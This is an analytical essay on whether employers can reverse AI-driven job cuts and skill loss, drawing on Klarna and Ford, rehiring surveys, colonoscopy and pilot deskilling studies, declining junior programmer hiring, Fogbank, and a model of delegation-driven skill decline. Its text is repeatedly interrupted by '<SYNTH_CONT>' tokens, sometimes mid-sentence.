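In February 2024 Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company, reported that a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month. That was two-thirds of the total, and the average chat took less than two minutes to resolve, according to CX Dive. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that the assistant was doing the work of 700 employees, Finextra reports. The company had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 people in a year by not replacing those who left, and he hoped to reach 2,000.

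The figure of 700 measured the amount of work, so it does not show how many people lost their jobs. Klarna also outsourced much of its customer service and was still using thousands of outside agents in 2025.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality." He now wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. The company began a pilot in which people would work remotely on an "Uber-type" model, as Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* calls it. It looked for students, people in rural areas and keen Klarna users, according to Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*, and hoped they would eventually replace the outsourced agents.

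The new jobs were different from the old ones. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer-service agents. ITPro reports that Siemiatkowski later said at the SXSW festival in London that the change did not necessarily mean mass rehiring.

Klarna's assistant was still handling two-thirds of enquiries in 2025, the same share as in its first month. By early 2026 Klarna said it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In November 2026 the company said it needed people for "complex, sensitive cases" and had begun hiring a "small number" of highly skilled staff directly, Hong (2026) reports in *‘AI rebounding’*.

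Klarna therefore reversed its policy on when a customer can talk to a person. This took far fewer people than withdrawing from AI would have. Replacing the assistant would take about 3,400 on-demand agents, each working ten hours a week.

### What Ford automated

Ford used AI for at least two kinds of quality work. On the assembly line, smartphone cameras check hoses and electrical connections. If the software finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who can fix it before the part moves on. Ford has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026).

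The other use was in design. In *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Rosenholtz quotes Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, as saying the company had mistakenly expected to get a high-quality product just by giving AI its design requirements. Those requirements didn't include much of what experienced engineers knew. CBT News reports that many of these engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge to train the AI.

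The veterans Ford has since recruited mainly make up for the weakness in design. They hold mandatory weekly reviews to catch ways a part might fail, before its blueprint reaches the factory. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. During testing, one specialist and his team found that part of the Ford Explorer's manual tailgate closure did not work. Ford still uses the cameras to check hoses.

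Accounts differ on when and how Ford found these people. Hong writes that Ford hired and promoted 350 engineers in June 2026, and the headline of Stan's *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (2026) describes all of them as rehired. Ford's own statements support neither version. On 25 June, Ford (2026) wrote that it had hired "roughly 300 veteran engineers" over the past few years. In a statement that Rosenholtz published on 2 July, Ford said it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent." Ford told reporters about the programme in June 2026, when it had already been running for about three years.

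Some of the 350 were former employees, and others came from suppliers and rival carmakers. Bloomberg's original report, carried in SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, describes "many" of them as former employees, but neither of Ford's statements gives a number.

It is also doubtful that AI pushed the experts out. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring, which Ford presented as a way to reduce bureaucracy. According to Stan, Poon was vague about why experienced people had left. If Carscoops is right, Ford lost the expertise first and then expected AI to make up for it. The case would then be better evidence of how long it takes to rebuild expertise than of the difficulty of undoing a decision to automate. On that account, Ford took about four years to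 start replacing the lost expertise and another three to recruit 350 people.

### What Ford gained

By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year, according to Rogelberg. Chief executive Jim Farley says falling warranty and recall costs now save the company "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars." In *4 Things to Know About Ford's Second-Quarter Results*, Ford's finance chief, House (2026), calls better quality central to the company's effort to cut $1 billion from its warranty and material costs this year. In *Ford Earnings*, a note for the investment research firm Morningstar, analyst Whiston (2026) agrees that Ford is controlling both costs well.

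Ford also came first among mass-market brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. The survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership, and JD Power (2026) found that quality had improved across the industry.

The veterans' contribution cannot be separated from the effects of Ford's other changes. In 2023 the company put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one manager. It also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, brought suppliers into the design process earlier and tested its software much more heavily. Its biggest gain in the JD Power survey was in infotainment. Ford attributes that gain to better software, and a review of hardware designs is unlikely to have caused it.

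The veterans also cannot redesign cars that customers have already bought. Ford set a record for recalls in 2025, when the recruitment was well under way. Rosenholtz notes that Ford was on course for fewer recalls in 2026, but that they might affect more vehicles. Chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra expects the numbers to fall as newer models replace older ones, but would not say when. The costs of Ford's reversal therefore include years of repairs as well as the engineers' salaries.

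### How common reversals are

Nobody knows how often employers bring people back after replacing them with AI. Bussewitz (2026) notes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* that companies don't always publicise these changes of mind. Most of the evidence comes from surveys by companies that sell services to employers. The table draws on Hong for SHL and Robert Half's US survey, on Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* for Canada, and on People Matters and Innovative Human Capital for Careerminds.

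| Survey | Who answered | Finding | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHL, June–July 2026 | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 19.1% in the US, and 16% overall, said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them back | Tests for assessing staff and applicants |
| Robert Half, US, mid-2026 | Hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI | 32% had reinstated the same or similar roles | Recruitment and staffing |
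| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% of employers that cut jobs while adopting AI had reinstated the same or very similar ones | Recruitment and staffing |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR leaders who had made layoffs in the past year | 52.1% said they had refilled eliminated roles within six months | Workforce planning services |

SHL's headline figure is hard to believe. About 160 million people have jobs in the US, so 19.1% of them would be about 30 million. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted 54,836 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. That count leaves out cuts that employers didn't announce or attributed to something else, but the true number is unlikely to be more than 100 times higher. Some respondents may have been thinking of a task they lost to AI and later got back.

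The survey is more useful as a guide to what people might ask for. Of those who said their employer had asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security and 40% wanted to know exactly how AI would be used in their role. In the US, 30% wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026).

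Only 8% said they would refuse to return on any terms, or about 26 of roughly 326 people, according to figures in SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). The survey left out anyone who was still unemployed. Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at SHL, told Bussewitz that many people do not want to go back to a company that laid them off, but SHL's survey suggests that most would consider it on the right terms.

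Robert Half asked about roles, and an employer can reinstate a role by hiring someone new, perhaps in another country, instead of bringing back a former employee. A reinstated role also does not always mean that the AI failed. Among the US managers who had reinstated roles, 40% said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, but 39% cited growing demand for their business.

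The Careerminds figures probably make reversals look faster than they are. Only employers that had made layoffs in the past 12 months were surveyed, so few could have waited more than a year to rehire, and 2.1% of respondents had. A company like Ford, which took years to notice what it was missing, would rarely appear in such a survey.

### Who pays for the return

Analysts disagree about whether returning workers will cost more or less than before. The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will have rehired 30% of the people they replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. Its competitor Forrester expects the jobs to come back offshore or at much lower wages, according to The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. Both could happen, because Ford needed people with decades of experience, who can demand high pay, whereas Klarna could train a student.

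Pay may not be the main obstacle to rehiring, even for an employer that needs its former staff. Suppose the thirty handlers who left the claims office each earned $40,000 a year. Over two years, the office has saved $2.4 million in wages, before subtracting the cost of the AI system. If all thirty came back for 20% more, and the ten who stayed got the same raise, the extra pay would be $320,000 a year, which the savings would cover for seven and a half years.

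An employer that rehires soon after cutting jobs has saved much less. After six months the office would have saved $600,000. Three months' severance pay for each handler would use up half of that, and recruitment and retraining at $10,000 per person would use up the rest. This may be why nearly a third of employers in the Careerminds survey, reported by The HR Digest, said that refilling roles had cost more than cutting them had saved. But the severance pay has already been spent by then, so it is no reason to delay rehiring.

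### What made these reversals possible

Former staff, or others with the same skills, were still available to hire. Ford could recruit from rivals and suppliers because those companies had kept their experienced engineers. If every carmaker had cut the same specialists at the same time, offering higher salaries would only have moved the shortage from one company to another. An insurance office that wants its claims handlers back has the same advantage only while other insurers still employ people to handle claims.

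The skills were also recent. A handler who left six months ago still remembers most of the job, and one who now works for another insurer may be getting better at it. How quickly an employer reverses its decision depends on how soon it notices the mistake. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service roles in 2025, saying that an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the bank was actually offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The bank admitted that its assessment was flawed and reversed the cuts. Unanswered calls are noticed immediately, but design mistakes can take longer to discover because a bad part may not fail until thousands of people have bought the car.

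Finally, neither Klarna nor Ford had to switch off its AI. Klarna's assistant still answered routine questions, so the company could start with a few people and add more as it learned where they helped. An employer that has to switch off an unsafe or illegal system can't bring people back so gradually, since it may need the whole workforce on the first day.

These conditions can weaken even if an employer lays nobody off. Workers may lose a skill while AI assists them, and an employer that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experienced workers to bring back.

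### A passing correction?

Rehiring may be a brief correction within a longer shift towards AI. Employers blamed AI for more than twice as many announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Models have also improved since many of the layoffs that employers now regret, so a company that cut jobs too early in 2024 might succeed with the same cut today. Klarna's assistant does more work now than it did before the company started recruiting again. At Ford, the veterans are improving the AI tools and training younger staff, which Rosenholtz interprets as training their own replacements.

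Employers' forecasts are a poor guide to how fast AI will reduce their workforces. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Now 39% expect a reduction in the coming year. They may also be overestimating, although they have much more capable models than last year's respondents did.

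If the correction is temporary, today's rehiring figures will overstate how easily employers can reverse later cuts. Ford's veterans are near the end of their careers, and many will have retired by the next time the company needs people with their experience.

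## Colonoscopy in Poland: skill lost while AI assists

Ford lost expertise when experienced people left, but experts who stay may also lose some of their ability if AI helps them with the work. The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from Polish doctors, who found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after they had begun using it on some days. Later studies in Japan and Norway found no lasting loss, and it is still unclear how quickly an expert can regain a lost skill.

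### What the doctors look for

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining on a screen. The aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

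Detection software analyses the video during the examination and marks suspicious spots on the screen. In an analysis of 20 randomised trials, the software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

### Fewer growths found without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on randomly chosen days and stayed off on the others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

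The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they had it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%).

Per 1,000 patients, that is 284 people with an adenoma found before and 224 after. The doctors would have missed every adenoma in about 60 people (margin of error 16 to 105), roughly one in five of those they would previously have identified. They found as many advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination as before. But an adenoma that is not yet cancer may become cancer, and restoring the doctor's skill later will not help a patient whose adenoma was missed unless that patient has another examination in time.

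On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was an apparent gain of 2.9 points over the AI-free days, but it was below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in the same way, by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

### Did AI cause the fall?

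The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would be a less worrying explanation for the lower rate on AI days, because doctors would then have found fewer with or without AI.

There is reason to suspect this because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres introduced AI. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since these patients replaced people coming for screening. But the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the records did not capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

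Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, which hardly changed the result. They note that the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That group was also slightly younger, and younger patients are less likely to have them. They argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI. None of this removes the effect of the screening suspension. Unlike the studies of Italy's ChatGPT block, the Polish study had no unaffected group for comparison.

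A few doctors also account for much of the fall. The detection rate for the five women in the study fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Compared with what each group would have detected at its earlier rate, the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their earlier rate may have been high by luck, in which case it would probably have fallen anyway. The same may be true of the two centres with the highest initial rates, which had the largest falls.

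The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which matters because a hurried examination finds less. Three of the Polish study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials when they replied to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter has the same title as the study. That is a fair description, since the fall was probably more than chance but nobody can yet say how much of it AI caused.

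### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the researchers compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same.

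This is reassuring about long-term use, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, and that improvement could hide a loss caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, also notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what happens when AI is withdrawn. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across.

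| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same. The results for the experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which account for most of the difference AI makes.

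*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review published in October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using medical AI. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura argues that the colonoscopy studies differ too much in length, patients and methods to support a firm conclusion.

### Does the skill come back?

The Polish doctors never stopped using AI, so the study cannot show what would have happened if they had. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would explain why their own study found none. But the Norwegian doctors used AI throughout the second phase, so nobody measured how well they could work without it then. They may have lost some skill and regained it, or never lost any.

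The timing gives only a loose limit. The experienced doctors' examinations in the third phase took place on average about four months after those in the second, and each doctor performed about 174 in that phase. If detection had dropped during each doctor's first 20 examinations and then recovered, the average for the whole phase would barely have changed.

Doctors should recover faster if they had become less attentive than if they had forgotten what adenomas look like. Budzyń and colleagues favour inattention as the explanation. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognise a growth. But doctors could keep waiting for the software's marks after it is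 switched off, and no study has measured how long that habit lasts.

### What pilots forget

Researchers have studied pilots' skills for much longer, because autopilots took over much of their work decades ago. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations, tracking the aircraft's position and recognising when something was wrong.

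Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found a similar pattern in pilots who flew regularly but relied on automation. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and turned off various systems. Most could still steer accurately by hand. But when navigating without the flight computer, the pilots missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. They also had trouble recognising failed instruments without automatic warnings. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

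Manual flying skills can decline too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less closely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large errors, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the path on average.

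The Polish results resemble this pattern in one respect. The doctors still got the tube to the far end of the bowel in about 99% of examinations, so their handling of it seems to have held up, but they noticed abnormalities less often. An employer that tests whether staff can still operate the equipment or fill in the forms may therefore miss an important decline in how often they notice problems.

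Asking staff about their skills is no substitute for testing them. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots rated their own skills highly but performed below the standard required for an airline pilot's licence.

Aviation rules reflect these differences in how fast skills fade. US pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but they may not fly on instruments after six months without practice. These rules set limits on how long a pilot can go without practice, but do not show how much practice it takes to recover. Neither Casner and colleagues nor Haslbeck and Hoermann measured that, since they did not retrain their pilots and test them again. The recovery times in Lambiotte's model depend on an assumed speed of relearning, and the colonoscopy and pilot studies do not provide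 a measured one to replace it.

### Practising without AI

An obvious precaution is to have experts regularly do some of their work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled "AI-off" practice, either in routine examinations or in simulations. They also want hospitals to separately record each doctor's results with and without AI, so that good results with AI do not hide a decline without it.

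The evidence that regular practice without AI would preserve skill comes mainly from pilots, whose recent practice predicts how well they fly by hand. In medicine the evidence is weak. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, says in Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now." The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice is enough. After the software arrived, its doctors still worked without AI in 47% of examinations, far more than any practice schedule would require. If AI did cause the fall, working unaided about half the time did not prevent it. Doctors may also need to know what they missed, and they can't learn that from an ordinary examination without AI.

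Practising on real patients without AI also means missing some adenomas. Suppose a clinic performs 10,000 colonoscopies a year and switches AI off for a tenth of them. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points, as in the randomised trials, doctors will find no adenoma in 81 patients a year in whom they would have found one with AI. Suppose also that the practice fully prevents a loss of skill as large as the one in Poland, which would otherwise lead doctors to miss adenomas in 60 of every 1,000 patients examined without AI. The practice would then prevent as many missed detections as it caused only if the clinic lost its AI for about 1,350 examinations, or seven weeks, each year.

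That is hard to justify as protection against short outages. It is easier to justify if the clinic might have to withdraw the software permanently, but only if the doctors would otherwise take a long time to recover their skills. If they would recover within a fortnight, the clinic could accept the temporary loss or schedule fewer patients until then. Whether the practice is worthwhile therefore depends on how quickly doctors recover, which is unknown. The harm to patients may also be much smaller with some doctors. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so switching it off for them might harm nobody.

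Simulated examinations avoid the risk to patients but take up doctors' time. In other kinds of work, people can practise on real cases with little risk and less extra time. In the claims office, a handler could decide a sample of claims before seeing the AI system's answers, then compare the two and investigate any disagreement before the office sends a letter. The claimant would lose at most a little time, and the handler would learn from each mistake. The office would also find out early if the system began refusing valid claims.

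Leaving practice to individual choice probably won't work. Of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues studied, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep their skills sharp. Only two also turned off the display that shows pilots how to steer, and none practised navigating without the flight computer. They were practising handling skills, which last longest, while neglecting the mental skills that fade. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that airline policies can restrict manual flying, and that some pilots avoid it for fear that the flight-data system will flag their mistakes. Employers that want staff to practise may have to promise not to punish them for mistakes the practice reveals.

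### Skills that nobody needs any more

Some lost skills may not be worth preserving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

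Detection software might follow the same course, and a hospital certain to keep it has little reason to pay for unaided practice. But surgery had years to adapt, and surgeons who had learned the older method could presumably still step in during that time. A hospital that lost its AI to a safety fault or a court order would immediately need doctors who can find adenomas without it. It could call on doctors like those in the Polish study, who had learned to do this long before the software existed, but not on beginners who had only ever worked with it.

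## Entry-level programming jobs: a skill pipeline that takes years to rebuild

Most expert programmers began as juniors, doing simple work for an employer while they learned. A skill pipeline is this sequence of hiring, practice and promotion that turns beginners into experts. US employers have been hiring fewer young people for programming and other jobs that AI can partly do, and AI is probably one of the reasons. An employer can start hiring juniors again within weeks, but those juniors will take years to become experts.

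### Fewer juniors in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the payroll company ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

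Software developers are in the most exposed group. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study monthly, shows large declines in employment for developers aged 22 to 25 and growth for those over 34. Batycka (2026), in *AI News*, cites Stanford's annual AI Index in reporting that employment among the youngest developers has fallen nearly 20% since late 2022.

Employers reduced these numbers mainly by hiring less. Young workers' chances of leaving or losing their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. This makes the change harder to notice than a round of layoffs. It is also harder to reverse, because employers can rehire programmers they laid off, but people who never got a first programming job haven't learned the work there. Ford, by contrast, could recruit veterans who had learned the work elsewhere.

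*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms. A firm counted as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 had by March 2025. Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others, again mainly because of slower hiring. Senior employment at adopters kept growing as before.

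Adopters' advertisements for junior jobs also became less likely to list tasks that AI can do, which is evidence that AI caused the decline. But the decline began in early 2023, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over, which resembles the "anticipatory disinvestment" that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If those employers expected too much of AI, the decline may be temporary, but the people they didn't hire will still have missed years of practice.

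### Interest rates and other explanations

US interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so expensive borrowing might explain the fall in hiring. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI still fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. However, the adjustment relies on data from before 2020 and may not fully capture how the 2022 increases affected office jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the same explanation using unexpected interest-rate changes and found no sign that junior employment was more sensitive to them at firms that had adopted AI.

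Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation has a larger effect, halving the 18-point fall to 9 points. This could mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates' prospects. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The exposed jobs had also boomed relative to other jobs during the pandemic and then declined. If the decline were only the end of that boom, it should have stopped in late 2022, when the gap between exposed and other jobs returned to its 2018–2019 level, but it continued for more than three years after that.

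The payroll data may exaggerate the national gap between the most and least exposed fifths. Between 2022 and 2024, that gap was 13 points at ADP's clients but only 2 points in a large government survey, where it could have been due to chance. The two sources agree much better on professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points), so the evidence is stronger for office work such as programming than for the whole economy.

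Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Programming jobs could still have fallen if graduates found other work. A graduate who becomes a sales assistant counts as employed but will not have the experience to be a senior programmer in six years.

AI is probably reducing junior hiring, but nobody can say by how much. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the declines before 2024 mostly to other causes. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that in July 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline.

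### What juniors learn when AI helps

Juniors who do get hired may learn less if AI does the work they used to practise on. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task using a software library that was new to them. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

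The largest gap was in debugging (finding and fixing errors), a skill people also need to check AI-written code. Among people who used the assistant, those who asked it to explain ideas tended to score well, while those who handed it the whole task scored poorly. The experiment lasted one session, so it cannot show whether juniors would catch up over months of work.

A larger trial among high-school students in Turkey had a similar result. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) found that students who had practised maths with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm.

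AI can also help workers learn. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-service agents whose AI system suggested replies. New agents improved faster with the system, and agents who had used it worked faster during outages than they had before using it. Customer service may be easier to learn this way than programming, because agents read each suggestion and see how the customer responds, while programmers can accept working code without reading it.

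### The shortage comes after hiring recovers

Suppose an industry employs 1,000 senior programmers and 5% of them leave the profession each year. It hires 50 juniors a year to replace them, and for simplicity, every junior becomes a senior after six years. The industry then halves its junior hiring from 2027 through 2031 and returns to 50 a year in 2032.

| Year | Juniors hired | Juniors who become seniors | Seniors at year end | Shortfall |
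|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2031 | 25 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2032 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2033 | 50 | 25 | 975 | 25 |
| 2035 | 50 | 25 | 929 | 71 |
| 2037 | 50 | 25 | 887 | 113 |
| 2042 | 50 | 50 | 912 | 88 |
| 2047 | 50 | 50 | 932 | 68 |

During the five years of reduced hiring, the industry saves money and has as many seniors as before, so an employer that judged the policy by its results in 2031 would conclude that it had worked. The shortage appears in 2033, after hiring has recovered, and peaks at about 113 seniors in 2037. It then shrinks by only 5% a year.

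*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models the same process across a whole economy. In the model, a large enough rise in productivity from AI makes firms freeze junior hiring. This later causes a shortage of seniors, which leads to a surge in junior hiring and then a surplus of seniors. Juniors in the model qualify at random times instead of after a fixed period, so the shortage would start earlier and build up more gradually than in the table.

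In the basic version of the model, employers might cause a shortage they can foresee, because a firm that keeps training juniors during the freeze gains no lasting advantage. Those juniors can work for any other firm as seniors. But if seniors are more productive at the firm that trained them, a firm that stops hiring juniors loses value later because it cannot hire equally good replacements.

### Why money cannot buy back the time

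As with Ford's engineers, higher salaries would mostly move senior programmers from one company to another, although they could persuade some to postpone retirement. If, from 2033, one in five of those who would have left each year stayed, the peak shortfall would be 69 instead of 113.

The industry could also train more juniors than usual. If it hired 100 a year in 2032 and 2033, the shortfall would almost disappear by the end of 2039, but the industry would have to start paying for them while it still had its full 1,000 seniors. If it waited until the shortage peaked in 2037, the extra juniors would not be ready until 2043, and seniors would have to spend more time teaching when there were fewest of them to do the work.

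Some of the six years is hard to shorten because programmers learn from the consequences of their decisions. A junior programmer may design a database in a week and discover two years later, when the company has ten times as many customers, why the design was a mistake. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish this tacit knowledge, acquired through practice and mentoring, from codified knowledge that can be learned from a textbook. Since the release of ChatGPT, experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that need more tacit knowledge.

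### Fogbank: paying to relearn

The US government had to rebuild a lost skill to make Fogbank, a classified material used in its W76 nuclear warheads. Production ended in 1989. When it later decided to refurbish the warheads, the government needed more Fogbank but could no longer make it. The US Government Accountability Office (2009) found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

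The agency built a new facility, but its first attempts to make usable Fogbank failed. It spent $69 million addressing the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was about a year late. These figures understate the harm from losing the skill, because they leave out the years the agency had already spent preparing to restart production.

Better records might not have been enough. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2009) explains that the material depended on an impurity that modern cleaning methods removed from one of the ingredients. The original workers did not know the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down.

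Relearning would usually be easier for programmers than it was for Fogbank's makers. Programmers can read old code, run it and test a change in minutes, while few people were allowed to work on Fogbank. But software also contains choices whose reasons nobody recorded. A line that looks redundant may prevent a failure that would otherwise happen once a year, and a programmer who removes it may not find out until the failure happens.

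### The "enrichment paradox"

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that dependence on AI could be far harder to reverse than Fogbank was. Their model, published in March, describes people's skill, *H*, and the share of work they delegate to AI, *D*, both between 0 and 1. Skill changes at the rate

α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first part is learning, which requires practice and is faster for people who already have some skill. The second part is forgetting, which increases with delegation. The constants α and β set the speed of learning and forgetting, while ε, normally 0.01, lets people with no skill learn slowly. Delegation grows when AI's ability, *K*, exceeds people's skill, and when other people delegate too.

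In simulations of 100 people, average skill falls sharply once AI capability, *K*, passes about 0.85. Average skill ends at 0.59 when *K* is 0.85, but at 0.16 when *K* is 0.90. Park and colleagues call this a paradox because better AI leaves people less capable. They estimate from exam and coding benchmarks that GPT-4 reached a *K* of 0.86 in March 2023 and that later models scored higher.

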